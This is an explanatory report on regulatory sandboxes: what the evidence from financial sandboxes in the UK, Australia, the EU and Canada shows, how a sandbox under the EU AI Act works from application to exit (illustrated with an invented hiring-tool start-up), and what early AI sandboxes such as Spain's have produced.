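Funding, survival and patents measure how well the firms did, but a firm can raise money for a product that leaves its customers worse off. Cornelli and colleagues state that their results do not show that sandboxes benefit society overall, and that in 2020 it was too early to assess the effects on consumers or financial stability. This lack of evidence about wider effects is Allen's main objection to treating the studies as support for sandboxes in general.

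Some individual tests gave the FCA encouraging results. Users of the savings tool saved more than a control group. Another firm used a digital currency to send money from the UK to South Africa, at rates the FCA reported as 5% to 50% cheaper than the best alternative. These results show that some products worked well during a test, but not how customers fared in the following years or how many lost money across all the tests. The FCA also said in 2019 that it could not quantify the sandbox's effect on competition, which was the official reason for having one.

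The financial studies did not measure whether regulators wrote or applied rules better after running a sandbox. This is the bigger gap for AI, because the EU expects its AI sandboxes to teach authorities how to apply a new law. The FCA appears to have used what it learned. For instance, it turned some of the informal steers from its advice service into general guidance that other firms could use, but this does not show that the guidance was any better as a result.

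Research on Canada gives some reason for doubt. Sarro, a law professor whose work Allen discusses, studied how Canadian securities regulators used sandboxes for crypto trading platforms. He found that they tended to act on a risk only when it resembled one they knew from traditional securities, or after it had harmed consumers badly enough to attract public attention. They also kept using their sandbox tools to supervise platforms long after those platforms had officially left the sandbox.

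## Where did financial sandboxes fall short?

Some financial sandboxes attracted hardly any firms. The FCA's scheme was more popular but reached only a tiny share of British financial companies, and outsiders learned little about what happened in the tests. Critics also argue that sandboxes favour the firms they admit, give investors false reassurance and weaken consumer protection. The evidence for these claims varies a lot and is weakest for harm to customers.

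### Schemes that few firms used

Australia tried to open its sandbox to every start-up that met a list of conditions, rather than making firms compete for places. In December 2016 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, introduced a licensing exemption for fintech companies. After notifying ASIC, a firm could test certain services without a licence for up to 12 months and with up to 100 retail clients.

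After a year, four firms had used the exemption, according to a review by ASIC (2017). One had tested advice and dealing in listed securities, two were testing similar services for deposit products, and one was acting as a credit intermediary. Over a dozen others had asked about it. The number of users later rose to five, and *Building FinTech Ecosystems* (Buckley, Arner and colleagues, 2020) reports seven.

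ASIC commissioner John Price was not surprised by the low uptake. In Money Management's *Just five firms using ASIC's sandbox*, he said many firms qualified for other exemptions and did not need the sandbox. He told InnovationAus that some start-ups that thought they needed a licence turned out not to need one. ASIC also argued that the sandbox exemption had encouraged firms to come forward and discuss their options.

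This is a reasonable defence of ASIC's work with start-ups, but most of the credit in it goes to the officials who answered questions. Szetho, an industry representative quoted in the same InnovationAus article, said that the exemption on its own "hasn't been successful". The government proposed looser conditions, including changes to the length of tests and the limits on them, and a new version of the sandbox replaced the exemption in September 2020.

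A more ambitious EU scheme was similarly disappointing. The DLT Pilot Regime, which began on 23 March 2023, exempts certain market operators from parts of EU financial law so that they can trade and settle securities using distributed ledger technology, the kind of shared database behind blockchains. A year later, no operator had obtained permission. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, was supposed to publish its first annual report on the regime, but told the European Commission that it did not intend to because there were no operators to report on (ESMA, 2024).

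In early April 2024, national authorities were considering four applications to the DLT Pilot Regime and expected eight more that year, according to PostTrade 360's *ESMA reports slow uptake of DLT Pilot Regime*. Three operators had permission when ESMA reviewed the regime in 2025. Live trading was still minimal, according to A&O Shearman's *ESMA report proposes amendments to DLT pilot regime for permanent adoption* (2025).

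ESMA attributed the slow start partly to the regime's novelty and partly to obstacles that an exemption cannot remove. For example, central banks did not offer a digital currency for the cash side of a trade, so a firm with permission to exchange digital bonds could still lack a suitable way for buyers to pay. There were also doubts about whether different systems could work together.

Two years is also a short time to build a securities market. Societe Generale's *DLT* (2025) reported growing interest from potential applicants, and ESMA proposed to amend the regime and make it permanent.

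The FCA never had this problem, perhaps because it offered firms a case officer, which the Australian exemption did not. *Regulatory sandboxes and innovation in practice* (2022), a dissertation chapter on the FCA's scheme, includes a survey of 32 fintech firms. A third said they wanted to enter the sandbox to make sure they complied with the law. Only half as many wanted a cheaper, easier or quicker licence.

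### Would advice alone help more firms?

If firms mainly want to talk to the regulator, a live test may be an expensive way to arrange those conversations. Buckley and colleagues argue that innovation hubs offer all the benefits people associate with sandboxes and avoid most of the drawbacks. They also think sandboxes often get credit for what hubs achieve.

They point out that the FCA's first five cohorts contained fewer than 120 firms, in a country with more than 60,000 licensed financial institutions, and that it received more than 500 requests for support in about eighteen months. They argue that a sandbox has to stay small because opening it to many kinds of firm would make consumer protection haphazard. Regulators therefore set strict entry conditions and work out the terms of each test individually, which takes a lot of staff time.

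Interviews with 21 fintech firms, 15 of which had been in the sandbox, give this argument some support. According to *Regulatory sandboxes and innovation in practice*, the important conversations about the law took place during the application, the licensing process and the planning of the test. Regulatory questions were supposed to be settled by the time the first customer signed up. More than half the firms said the test was wholly or mainly about whether the product was viable under the rules, and less about whether the technology worked. Allen similarly infers that guidance is far more valuable to participants than relief from rules.

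But the numbers do not show that hubs give better value. A firm that requests support may not receive useful help, and answering an enquiry takes much less work than supervising a six-month test. The comparison with 60,000 institutions is also harsh, since most have nothing new to test.

Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. Buckley and colleagues describe a typical sandbox as a scheme that automatically relieves firms of certain requirements once they pass an entry test. They describe hubs as giving advice and also letting firms ask for adjustments to the rules. Under these definitions, the Australian exemption is a pure sandbox, and much of what the FCA does in its sandbox is hub work.

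However, a hub that only answers questions cannot give a start-up the licence it needs to serve its first customer. Buckley and colleagues accept that sandboxes are very useful in markets with many start-ups that face regulatory barriers. They mainly object to countries opening a sandbox without a hub in the hope of needing fewer staff. They even support calling a hub a "sandbox" if the name helps win political backing.

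Staffing problems can undermine a sandbox even after it has attracted applicants. As Marcelin notes, the World Bank warned in 2020 that the extra administrative work and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits. In the FCA interviews, several firms said that experienced, fairly senior officials had run the early cohorts and that more junior staff later took over. They said the junior staff knew less law and had less authority to make decisions, so talking to them was less useful. Some of these firms were repeating what others in the industry had told them, but a few had been through more than one cohort.

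### An advantage over rivals

When sandbox places are scarce, getting one can help a firm beat its competitors. Knight and Mitchell argue in *The Sandbox Paradox* that this problem is inherent to sandboxes, because a sandbox must offer firms something valuable or they will not join, but whatever it offers puts similar firms outside at a disadvantage.

Suppose two companies want to launch competing payment apps, and only the first gets into a sandbox. It obtains a limited licence and starts finding customers while the second is still preparing a full application. The regulator tells the first company how it interprets the rules, while the second has to pay a law firm for a less certain opinion. If the sandbox only admits novel products, the second company's chances of getting in may fall further once its rival is on the market.

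Knight and Mitchell also worry about lobbying. A place in a sandbox is worth more when few firms have one, so firms already inside have a reason to press the regulator to keep others out. They present this as a risk and acknowledge there was little data on whether it had happened. Hellmann and colleagues found that more start-ups appeared in industries with a sandbox firm, which is weak evidence against the idea that competitors suffer.

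Some participants in the FCA sandbox complained of the opposite, that the regulator favoured established companies. In the interviews, several said they had to give customers all documents on paper, which prevented them from testing fully digital products. They believed this was a habit that suited older firms rather than a legal requirement, and that the FCA was unwilling to challenge it.

Regulators can make access fairer. Utah's sandbox counts the presence of a competitor in an applicant's favour, whereas the FCA counts similar products against an applicant. Utah's officials must also explain rejections in writing. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau let firms use public information about an existing, similar product to request the same assurance, and it allowed trade associations to help their members gain access.

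Australia's original exemption was open to any eligible firm, which removed most of the scope for favouritism, but it offered little of the individual attention that made the British scheme attractive. A regulator with limited staff cannot give every firm a case officer, so it has to choose between treating firms equally and helping a few closely.

### When admission looks like approval

Investors and customers may take a product's presence in the sandbox as a sign that the regulator has approved it. Brown and Piroska (2021), in *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance*, call a version of this problem "riskwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. In riskwashing, a regulator makes a product seem less risky through activities that only superficially resemble real efforts to assess and reduce risk.

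They give three reasons why the FCA's sandbox has this effect. A test on a small, selected group of customers cannot show what a product would do to the wider financial system. Outsiders cannot see the discussions between the firm and the regulator, so it is easy to present the risks selectively. The regulator's officials also help shape the product, which makes it hard for them to judge it independently at the end.

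The third point is plausible, since the case officer helps design the test, but Brown and Piroska overstate the FCA's role. They write that the firm and the FCA jointly decide whether to offer the product more widely, but the firm makes that decision. They also had to rely on public documents and secondary sources because the FCA's sandbox team declined to answer their detailed questions.

There is better evidence that people find admission reassuring. Some firms interviewed for *Regulatory sandboxes and innovation in practice* said that acceptance alone, before any test, made their products seem credible. FCA staff sometimes spoke to potential partners on a firm's behalf. One founder took a hesitant insurer to a meeting with the FCA and reported that officials told it, "you have got to do it now". The insurer then went ahead.

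Most firms interviewed found the FCA's process demanding, and the interviews gave no sign that its risk assessment was weaker than in ordinary licensing. The dissertation chapter therefore concludes that its evidence can neither confirm nor refute the charge of riskwashing. People seem to treat a place in the sandbox as a sign of safety, but it is still unclear whether the checks justify their confidence.

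Many sandboxes require participants to state that the regulator does not endorse them, and Knight and Mitchell recommend that all sandboxes require this. But a disclaimer may do little to stop people from treating admission as an endorsement while admission remains selective. The FCA has said that testing helped firms raise money by giving investors and partners more certainty, so it regards some of this reassurance as a benefit.

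### Consumer protection

Allen argues that sandboxes sacrifice public protections for innovations that may benefit only the companies that make them. She also worries that an agency that has chosen a firm and feels partly responsible for its success can become a "cheerleader", a term she takes from the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern. Officials who get most of their information from the firm may also come to share its view of the risks.

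The first objection applies to some schemes more than others. Australia let start-ups operate without a licence if they met consumer protection conditions. The FCA promised that its restricted licences would not lower standards but would set requirements in proportion to the risk, which is smaller for a company with 50 customers than for one with 5,000. Participants said the FCA rarely compromised on the rules themselves, and some found its sandbox no faster or easier than standard licensing.

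Canada's crypto sandboxes, where regulators were slow to act on unfamiliar risks, offer better evidence for Allen's concerns. *Sandbox Fictions* (Sarro, 2025) explains that a trial under temporary rules ideally helps the regulator work out how to adapt the permanent ones, but in Canada the temporary arrangements continued. Sarro concludes that the Canadian experience gives at least some weight to the concern that sandboxes put innovators ahead of consumers.

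Competition between countries could make these problems worse. A government that wants to attract fintech companies may relax its sandbox's conditions, and its neighbours may follow. The desire to compete is well documented. In its 2015 plan, the FCA spoke of remaining "Europe's leading FinTech Hub", and Arizona said its sandbox sent a strong message that the state was leading the way.

It is harder to show that this competition has lowered standards. Australia set out to relax its limits after few firms used the first exemption. But the new version also required products to pass tests of innovation and public benefit, and let ASIC block firms that did not qualify. Arizona and Utah cannot release a company from federal law, which limits how lenient they can be. In 2020 Knight and Mitchell thought the size of the risk was still unknown.

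Some sandbox firms have failed. Buckley and colleagues studied 63 companies that were founded between 2015 and 2018 and took part in the FCA's first four cohorts, and found that 17 of them (27%) were no longer operating. The FCA had reported that about 80% of the firms that successfully tested were still in business, but that figure included HSBC and Barclays and left out firms that never completed a test.

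Neither figure is strong evidence about consumer protection. Young companies often fail, and a firm can close without costing its customers anything, especially if it follows the exit plan that the FCA requires, while a firm that survives may do so by selling a bad product. Without a record of complaints, losses and compensation, no one can tell whether customers in a sandbox fare worse than those of ordinary financial firms.

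### What regulators learned and published

A sandbox gives a regulator information only about the firms that join it. Allen points out that these firms do not include companies that designed their products to comply with existing law or companies that claim the law does not apply to them. The latter may well be the companies a regulator most needs to understand.

The FCA also did not design the tests as experiments on the rules. In such an experiment, a regulator could apply a disclosure rule to some comparable firms but not to others, then compare the results to find out whether the rule protects customers. The FCA instead learned from individual cases, which might not be typical of the technology or its risks. *Regulatory sandboxes and innovation in practice* warns that officials could mistake such "pseudo-experiments" for solid evidence and base rules for a whole industry on them.

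The FCA did use the tests in its policy work. Several firms said their cases had informed its position on particular innovations, and the FCA called its earlier experimentation "invaluable" when it developed a framework for cryptoassets. But "invaluable" is the regulator's own assessment, and there is no good estimate of how often a test led to a rule change.

Other firms could learn even less, because a company that fails at any stage of the FCA's process does not have to explain publicly what went wrong. A competitor may then spend months on an idea that the regulator has already found unworkable. Some of the firms interviewed suggested that the FCA set up an alumni network where former participants could share their experience.

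Knight and Mitchell note that the FCA's public reports did not seem to contain detailed legal analysis. They recommend something closer to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's no-action letters. Such a letter formally protects only the firm that requested it, but it often sets out the facts and legal reasoning, and other firms use it to predict how the regulator would treat them.

A regulator can often explain publicly how it interpreted a rule without revealing how the product works. Companies would have good reason to object if it published their designs or business plans, and Knight and Mitchell accept that trade secrets should stay private and that some answers are too specific to help anyone else. Publishing the other guidance would also make the sandbox fairer, because a rejected firm could read what its competitor was told.

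## How does a sandbox under the AI Act work, from application to exit?

A company that enters an AI sandbox can test its system under supervision, with advice from the authority and protection from certain fines. It does not receive a licence or a certificate of compliance, and it remains liable for any damage the test causes.

Articles 57 to 59 of the AI Act, which the Digital Omnibus partly rewrote in July 2026, define the sandbox and its legal effects. *Article 58* leaves much of the detail, such as selection criteria and exit procedures, to the European Commission, which adopted an Implementing Regulation on 10 November 2026. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a page on a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, reproduces the regulation's recitals, the opening paragraphs that explain the purpose of the binding articles. Authorities and courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but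 recitals create no duties.

This section follows an invented company, Sifter, through each step. Sifter has twelve employees and a tool that ranks job applicants. It built the tool on a language model licensed from a much larger company and trained the ranking part on past hiring decisions from three employers. The tool reads the applications for each vacancy and scores every applicant from 0 to 100. Hiring is a high-risk use, so Sifter faces the full requirements if it launches the tool on or after 2 December 2027.

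Two of those requirements worry the company. The Act requires human oversight, but Sifter does not know how much a recruiter has to do when 300 people apply for a job. It also has to check the tool for bias, but it has no data on applicants' ethnic origin.

### Who can apply

An employer that only uses AI cannot apply alone, but it can apply as a partner of a provider or prospective provider. Sifter applies with a logistics company willing to try the tool on its vacancies for warehouse supervisors.

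A system does not have to be high-risk to enter a sandbox. In a 2025 report for FARI, a Brussels institute for AI research, Genicot points out that the Act opens sandboxes to any provider that meets the criteria, although one of their main aims is to help with compliance. A company whose system faces few legal requirements would therefore have little reason to apply.

A sandbox is for systems that are not yet on the market, so Sifter has to apply before it starts selling.

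Cars, aircraft and, since the Omnibus, machinery come under their own safety laws. The sandbox articles cover high-risk AI in these products only once those laws include the AI Act's requirements. According to the Omnibus text on EUR-Lex, the new requirements for machinery should apply by 2 August 2028. A company developing an AI safety system for industrial machines may be unable to get a sandbox place under the Act before then.

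### How the authority chooses

Marcelin notes that the Commission must set up a single website with information about all the sandboxes. Sifter applies to the authority in its own country, which first checks whether the company is eligible and then assesses the project against common selection criteria.

One criterion is whether the project faces a real difficulty, such as an unclear legal requirement or having nowhere to test. Sifter's question about human oversight fits this criterion well. Another criterion is how much the authority and the wider sector would learn. The question helps here too, because every company with a similar tool will need the same answer.

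Sifter has more trouble showing that its tool is innovative. Software that ranks applicants is common, which would count against it at the FCA. Under the broader view in the recitals on Europalov, new ways of complying with the law or protecting fundamental rights also count. Sifter can point to a feature that shows recruiters which parts of an application raised or lowered its score.

The authority also looks at the benefit to the public. The FCA asks whether customers are likely to get a better deal, but the AI authorities may consider the effect on a whole sector, on competitiveness and on Europe's AI industry. A hiring tool could therefore, in principle, do well on this criterion without benefiting job applicants.

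Projects can be at different stages of development, and the authority may weigh their maturity against its own capacity. It can limit the number of places to what its staff can handle, add criteria if it can justify them, and concentrate on certain sectors for a time. If Sifter's authority starts with healthcare and energy, it may reject even a strong application from a recruitment company.

### Priority, fees and appeals

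Small and medium-sized companies get priority if they meet the criteria and have a registered office or branch in the EU. The EU defines these as companies with fewer than 250 employees that stay below certain financial limits, so Sifter qualifies easily. But many other applicants may qualify too. Very small start-ups make up most of the applicants to the FCA's sandbox and advice service, and if AI sandboxes attract a similar mix, priority will give Sifter little advantage.

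Sifter pays nothing unless its project causes exceptional costs, which the authority must announce in advance. Public bodies get the same terms. The authority may charge larger companies for its services, but no more than the services cost.

Free help for selected companies somewhat resembles a subsidy, and EU law restricts subsidies. The recitals treat guidance and supervision as typically part of an authority's public role, but leave any commercial services subject to the state aid rules. This answers the legal question, but competitors outside the sandbox still have to pay for their own legal advice.

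The authority has three months to decide. Unlike the FCA, it must give reasons for a rejection and allow an appeal. Sifter can challenge both a finding that it is ineligible and the outcome of the selection. Under the recitals, the appeal procedure should include a hearing and access to the file. For a start-up with limited cash, though, an appeal could easily take too long.

If the sandbox opens on the last permitted day in 2027 and Sifter applies immediately, even the normal wait could last until 2 November, a month before the high-risk duties start. Sifter would then have to postpone its launch until after the test or launch without the test. The recitals encourage countries to run pilot projects before they formally appoint their authorities, which would give some companies more time.

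### The sandbox plan

In this example, the authority accepts Sifter at the end of October, and Sifter decides to delay its launch. The company and the authority must then agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the project's aims, methods, conditions and timetable. Sifter must also know the terms of participation before it enters, and can accept them with an electronic signature.

The plan might look like this:

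| Part of the plan | What Sifter and the authority agree |
|---|---|
| Aims | Find out whether the ranking disadvantages any group, and what a recruiter must do to oversee it properly |
| First phase, January to March 2028 | The tool scores about 300 applicants, but recruiters decide without seeing the scores |
| Second phase, April to June 2028 | Recruiters see the ranking of about 300 new applicants, and must read an application before rejecting it |
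| Safeguards | Sifter reports results every month, and the second phase starts only with the authority's agreement |
| End | Testing stops on 30 June 2028 |

The Act sets no standard length for participation in a sandbox. The period has to suit the project's size and complexity, and the authority can extend it. Six months would be typical for an FCA test, but an AI sandbox can also cover development and training, so some projects will probably need longer.

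In the plan, the authority also commits to providing certain help. It can refer Sifter to testing facilities funded by the EU or the member state, and involve standards organisations, notified bodies or civil society groups. For a hiring tool, a trade union or an anti-discrimination organisation would be an obvious choice, but the recitals suggest involving them only "where appropriate".

Sifter may not be able to answer all the authority's questions, because another company developed the underlying language model. Once the high-risk duties apply, the two companies must have a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help Sifter needs to comply with the Act. Without one, the authority could be supervising a tool whose most important component neither it nor Sifter can explain.

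### Testing on real applicants

Real-world testing is optional, so Sifter could run its tool only on old applications whose outcomes it already knows. This would be safer, but it would not answer the question about human oversight, because Sifter needs to see whether recruiters disagree with the ranking when they see it.

Real-world testing under the Act does not count as putting a system on the market if the test meets the legal conditions, so Sifter can use its tool on real vacancies before completing a conformity assessment. The authority and the company must specifically agree on the safeguards. The Act also permits some real-world tests outside a sandbox and has separate rules on consent.

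Under the Omnibus, a company that tests in real-world conditions inside a sandbox now includes its testing plan in the sandbox plan, so Sifter has only one document to negotiate.

Applicants face much more risk in the second phase than in the first. The scores cannot influence any decision in the first phase because recruiters never see them. In the second phase, a poor ranking could cost someone a job even though the recruiter has to read the application, because people may defer to a score without noticing.

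### Which personal data Sifter can use

Data protection law continues to apply in a sandbox. If a project involves personal data, the authority running the sandbox must involve the data protection authority, which supervises that part of the project within its own powers. The same applies to other authorities whose responsibilities cover part of the project, including those that protect fundamental rights.

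Article 59 makes one significant exception by allowing participants to develop, train and test an AI system in the sandbox using personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. For example, a team building a system to detect a disease earlier could train it on scans that hospitals took to treat patients.

The exception covers only systems that serve a substantial public interest in certain areas:

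- public safety and health
- the environment
- sustainable energy
- transport and critical infrastructure
- public administration and services

Participants must also show that anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. They must keep the personal data in a separate, protected environment and delete it at the end. The processing must not lead to decisions about the people in the data. The authority must publish a short summary of the project.

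Sifter's tool for a private logistics company is very unlikely to qualify under Article 59, so Sifter needs another legal basis under ordinary data protection law to train on old job applications from its three earlier customers. A tool for recruiting civil servants would have a better case, since it might improve public administration.

Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, does help Sifter, both inside and outside a sandbox. It lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Sifter must first establish that it cannot do this with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must then restrict access to the sensitive data, record why it needed the data, and delete it once the bias is corrected.

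Sifter could therefore ask applicants to state their ethnic origin on a voluntary form and compare scores across ethnic groups. It could not pass the answers to the logistics company, because Article 4a bars other parties from seeing them. The data protection authority's advice would be useful, because a mistake with this kind of data could have serious consequences.

### If the test finds a problem

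In the first phase, 120 of the 300 applicants (40%) are women, but only 15 of the tool's top 60 (25%) are. Sifter finds that the tool gives low scores to people with gaps in their employment, and that many of the women had taken time off to look after children.

Article 57 requires adequate mitigation of any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Sifter retrains the tool without employment dates and runs it again on the same applications. The top 60 now includes 22 women, or 37%. The authority accepts this and allows the second phase to begin.

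If Sifter had found no effective remedy, the authority could have suspended the test or removed the company from the sandbox, temporarily or for good. It would then have had to inform the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps enforce the Act. The authority keeps its normal supervisory and corrective powers throughout the project.

The FCA can waive one of its own rules for a test, but the AI Act gives authorities no general power to excuse a sandbox participant from the high-risk requirements. They can use only the discretion the law already allows them, and the Act requires them to use it to support innovation.

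### Fines and damages

Authorities cannot impose an administrative fine on Sifter under the AI Act for its sandbox project if it keeps to the plan and the terms of participation, and follows the sandbox authority's guidance in good faith. Suppose that authority advises that having a recruiter read each application before rejecting it is enough oversight. If another authority later takes a stricter view, Sifter may have to change its tool, but it should not have to pay a fine for what it did in the sandbox.

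The protection ends if Sifter departs from the plan, for example by letting the logistics company also use the ranking for office jobs. It also depends on good faith, so Sifter could not hide a bias problem and then rely on advice that the authority gave without knowing about it. It is less clear whether the protection covers the logistics company, because the condition in the Act refers to prospective providers and does not mention partners that use the system.

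Fines under the AI Act are modest for a company of Sifter's size. The maximum fine for breaching most high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Large companies face the higher of the two amounts and small companies the lower. If Sifter's annual turnover is €1.5 million, its maximum fine is €45,000.

A data protection fine could be far larger, up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious breaches. Small companies have no lower ceiling, although any fine must be proportionate. The sandbox can protect Sifter from these fines too, but only if the data protection authority was actively involved in supervising the tool and gave guidance on compliance. Sifter should therefore make sure the plan gives that authority an active role in the project.

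Sifter is still liable for damages under ordinary law if the test harms third parties. A rejected applicant who suffers a loss because of a faulty ranking can bring whatever claim national law allows, even if Sifter followed every instruction it received. The Act does not require the company to set aside money for such claims, whereas the FCA expects firms to have the means to compensate test customers.

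### What Sifter takes away

At the end of the project, Sifter can ask for written proof of the activities it successfully completed. The authority also writes an exit report, which describes what the participants did, the results and what they learned.

Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take both documents "positively" into account to speed up conformity assessment to a reasonable extent. Under the recitals on Europalov, leaving a sandbox is neither an approval to launch the system nor a presumption of conformity. An authority that finds a flaw in Sifter's tool can therefore still order the company to correct it, even if the exit report is favourable.

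The faster assessment is of little use to Sifter, because no outside body assesses its tool. Among the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems currently involve notified bodies, according to the Omnibus text on EUR-Lex. Sifter carries out its own conformity assessment and can use the exit report as evidence. It can also fill in a simplified form for its technical documentation, but any small company can do that, even if it hasn't been in a sandbox.

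A company with an AI medical device has more to gain. If a notified body has to assess the device, good records from the sandbox might help avoid repeating some of the work. Notified bodies may take part in the sandbox, as long as this does not compromise their later assessment.

For Sifter, the report is more likely to matter after launch. If a market surveillance authority in another member state questions the tool in 2029, Sifter can use the report to show how it found the problem with employment gaps and what it did in response. Participation in one country's sandbox has the same legal effects throughout the EU, so that authority has to give the report the same favourable consideration as one of its own.

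Other companies may never see the report. It can be published only if both Sifter and the authority explicitly agree, according to the text of the Act's sandbox chapter on Prighter. The Commission and the European AI Board, which brings together the member states, also need Sifter's agreement to read it. Sifter might well refuse, since competitors could use the report to avoid a mistake that took it three months to find.

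The authority must report on its sandbox every year, including incidents and lessons learned, and publish at least a summary. This goes further than the FCA's occasional reviews. But the authority may write in the summary only that a project examined human oversight in recruitment, and another company would not learn from that how much a recruiter has to read. Under the Implementing Regulation's recitals, results should reach a wide audience and authorities should respect confidentiality. The authorities will largely have to work out for themselves how to reconcile the two.

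### The AI Office's own sandbox

The AI Office may, but need not, open an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises directly. The Omnibus's recitals describe two main groups of these systems.

The first consists of AI systems built on a general-purpose AI model (one that can serve many purposes) by the same company or corporate group that develops the model. The second consists of AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, or that themselves qualify as one. EU law reserves this label for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. National authorities keep responsibility in some cases, particularly where a sector has its own supervisor.

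Sifter licenses its model from another company, so it belongs in a national sandbox. A few changes to the facts would lead to a different one:

| System | Where it could apply |
|---|---|
| Sifter's ranking tool | National sandbox |
| A ranking tool from the company that develops the underlying model | AI Office sandbox, if there is one |
| A ranking tool that a very large job platform develops for its own site | AI Office sandbox, if there is one |
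| A ranking tool that an EU agency develops to hire its own staff | Sandbox of the European Data Protection Supervisor, if there is one |

Small companies and slightly larger ones, which the EU calls small mid-caps, would have priority in the AI Office's sandbox. However, few companies of that size develop their own general-purpose models, and fewer still run a platform with 45 million users, so the companies with the most reason to use this sandbox may not have priority.

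The arrangement would also give the Commission several roles. Its AI Office would advise a company in the sandbox and later act as the market surveillance authority for the company's product. If the product needed an outside conformity assessment, the Commission would be responsible for that too. Brown and Piroska's objection to the FCA's double role would be stronger here, since the FCA lets the firm decide whether to launch.

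## What have AI sandboxes shown so far?

AI sandboxes have helped companies interpret the law and helped regulators write guidance. But the authorities that run them have published very little about how well the tested systems worked, so there is hardly any evidence yet that a sandbox makes an AI system safer.

Most of these schemes also differ from the FCA's original sandbox, where firms test products on real customers. Some only give advice, and others let developers try out a system on data. The table compares four schemes.

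| Scheme | Participants | Main activity | Tests on real people or in real settings | What the authority published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain's AI sandbox, 2025 to 2026 | 12 systems, of which 11 finished | Advice and simulated conformity assessments | None described | 16 general guides |
| AI Airlock for medical AI in the UK, since 2024 | 11 developers in two phases | Tests run by the developers, plus expert workshops | Some | Programme reports and case studies |
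| FCA's Supercharged Sandbox, 2025 | About 22 accepted | Experiments with shared data and AI tools | None described | Application figures |
| AI products in the FCA's original sandbox | No separate count | Live tests | Yes | Short descriptions of some firms |

### Legal advice from data protection authorities

Data protection authorities in Norway, France and the UK run sandboxes that mostly give legal advice to selected projects. Marcelin notes that a European Parliament publication listed British and Norwegian sandboxes for AI products in 2022, two years before the EU adopted the AI Act.

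Success in this kind of sandbox is a good sign that a project respects data protection law, but very weak evidence that the system works. Suppose a hospital wants to train a model on old scans to detect tumours. The authority can explain whether the hospital may use the scans and what it has to tell the patients. That advice could prevent a serious breach of privacy, but the hospital would still have to find out for itself how many tumours the model misses.

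Under the AI Act, a sandbox has to deal with both questions when a project uses personal data. Germany has tried this kind of cooperation. Its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, wrote the final report of the *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project* (2026) with the federal data protection commissioner and the digital ministry of the state of Hesse.

### How Spain chose its twelve systems

Spain opened the EU's first AI sandbox in April 2025 under a government decree that predates the AI Act. The decree, *Real Decreto 817/2023* (2023), set up a scheme for testing the requirements of the draft Act, starting from the version the Council had agreed in November 2022. The government wanted to find out how companies could meet these requirements in practice, and then write guides for everyone else.

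The Act's high-risk duties had not taken effect when the sandbox closed, so participants did not need relief from them or protection from fines for breaching them. Participants were volunteers preparing for those duties, and the decree ruled out paying them.

The decree was broader than the AI Act in that it also admitted products already on the market if they were being substantially changed. The Act's sandboxes are for systems that have not yet launched. Companies that only used an AI system could join if its provider took part too.

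Spain's digital ministry received 44 applications by the end of January 2025 and announced its provisional choice of 12 systems about nine weeks later. The criteria included innovation, public interest, maturity and how well the company could explain its algorithm. Officials also looked for a variety of companies and uses. In *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025), the ministry described the systems it had selected:

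| Area | Systems |
|---|---|
| Essential services | Credit scoring from bank transactions; transcription of emergency calls in Galicia |
| Biometrics | Age checks at vending machines; facial recognition in crowds |
| Employment | Ranking of applicants on the job site InfoJobs; matching of freelancers with projects |
| Critical infrastructure | Detection of incidents in transport; cybersecurity for the remote management of electricity distribution |
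| Machinery | An Airbus assistant that answers questions about operating instructions |
| Medical devices | A sleep platform that uses wearable sensors; automated phone calls to monitor patients |
| In vitro diagnostics | Prediction of the risk of diabetes, obesity and similar diseases |

The InfoJobs tool calculates how well each CV fits a vacancy, so it is a real counterpart to Sifter, the invented company in the previous section. The Airbus assistant, like Sifter, depends on another company's technology, in this case Google's Gemini model.

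This variety suited the aim of writing general guides, but one or two systems in each area were too few to show what is typical of hiring tools or medical AI. The selection criteria also favoured mature systems from companies able to explain them, and such systems may well be better than average.

### What the Spanish participants did

In the sandbox's three phases, companies first received training and advice, then analysed and adapted their systems, and finally dealt with compliance. The ministry's announcement, *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), describes the last phase as "verification of compliance", but a second version with the same date has "support" instead of "verification".

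Under the decree, every participant agreed an implementation plan with the ministry and could receive draft guides and individual advice. The company then adapted its system, assessed its own compliance and submitted the paperwork. Officials examined mainly the documents on quality management, the technical design and the plan for monitoring the system after launch. If they were satisfied, the company presented its assessment and had to justify it.

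If officials were not satisfied, the company had three months to fix the problems. Officials could also demand specific tests, and a company that still fell short had to leave the sandbox. This was a real check, but it relied largely on the company's own documents. Personal data had to stay in the participants' own systems, which would have made it harder for officials to repeat a bias test themselves.

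AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, reports in *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025) that sandbox participants went through simulated conformity assessments. These covered paperwork, such as risk records, and technical matters, such as robustness, demographic bias and error rates. AESIA defines the sandbox as a place to test a system "under real conditions", but it does not describe any test on members of the public.

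AESIA also gives no results from the bias and error tests. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the InfoJobs ranking disadvantaged women, whether the emergency transcripts were less accurate for callers with certain accents, or how many faults the companies found and corrected.

Besides AESIA, the supervisors involved included the data protection authority, the Bank of Spain and the aviation safety agency, according to the ministry's *El Gobierno facilita a las empresas guías de apoyo* (2025). Their involvement is useful experience for AI Act sandboxes, where a single project can also concern several authorities.

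The decree required participants to report serious incidents. The closing announcements do not mention any, which could mean that there were none or that the ministry did not think they belonged in a press release. The decree also included a later stage in which companies would set up a system to monitor their products in use. The ministry's description of the three phases does not mention this stage, so it is unclear how much monitoring took place.

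### What Spain published

The main result of Spain's sandbox is a set of 16 guides that the government published in December 2025. Two introduce the AI Act, thirteen explain particular requirements, such as risk management and data governance, and the last is a checklist tool. They are not binding, but because the official technical standards are late, the guides may be the most practical help available to a small company. Spain gave companies more useful guidance than the FCA, which published little detailed legal analysis from its tests.

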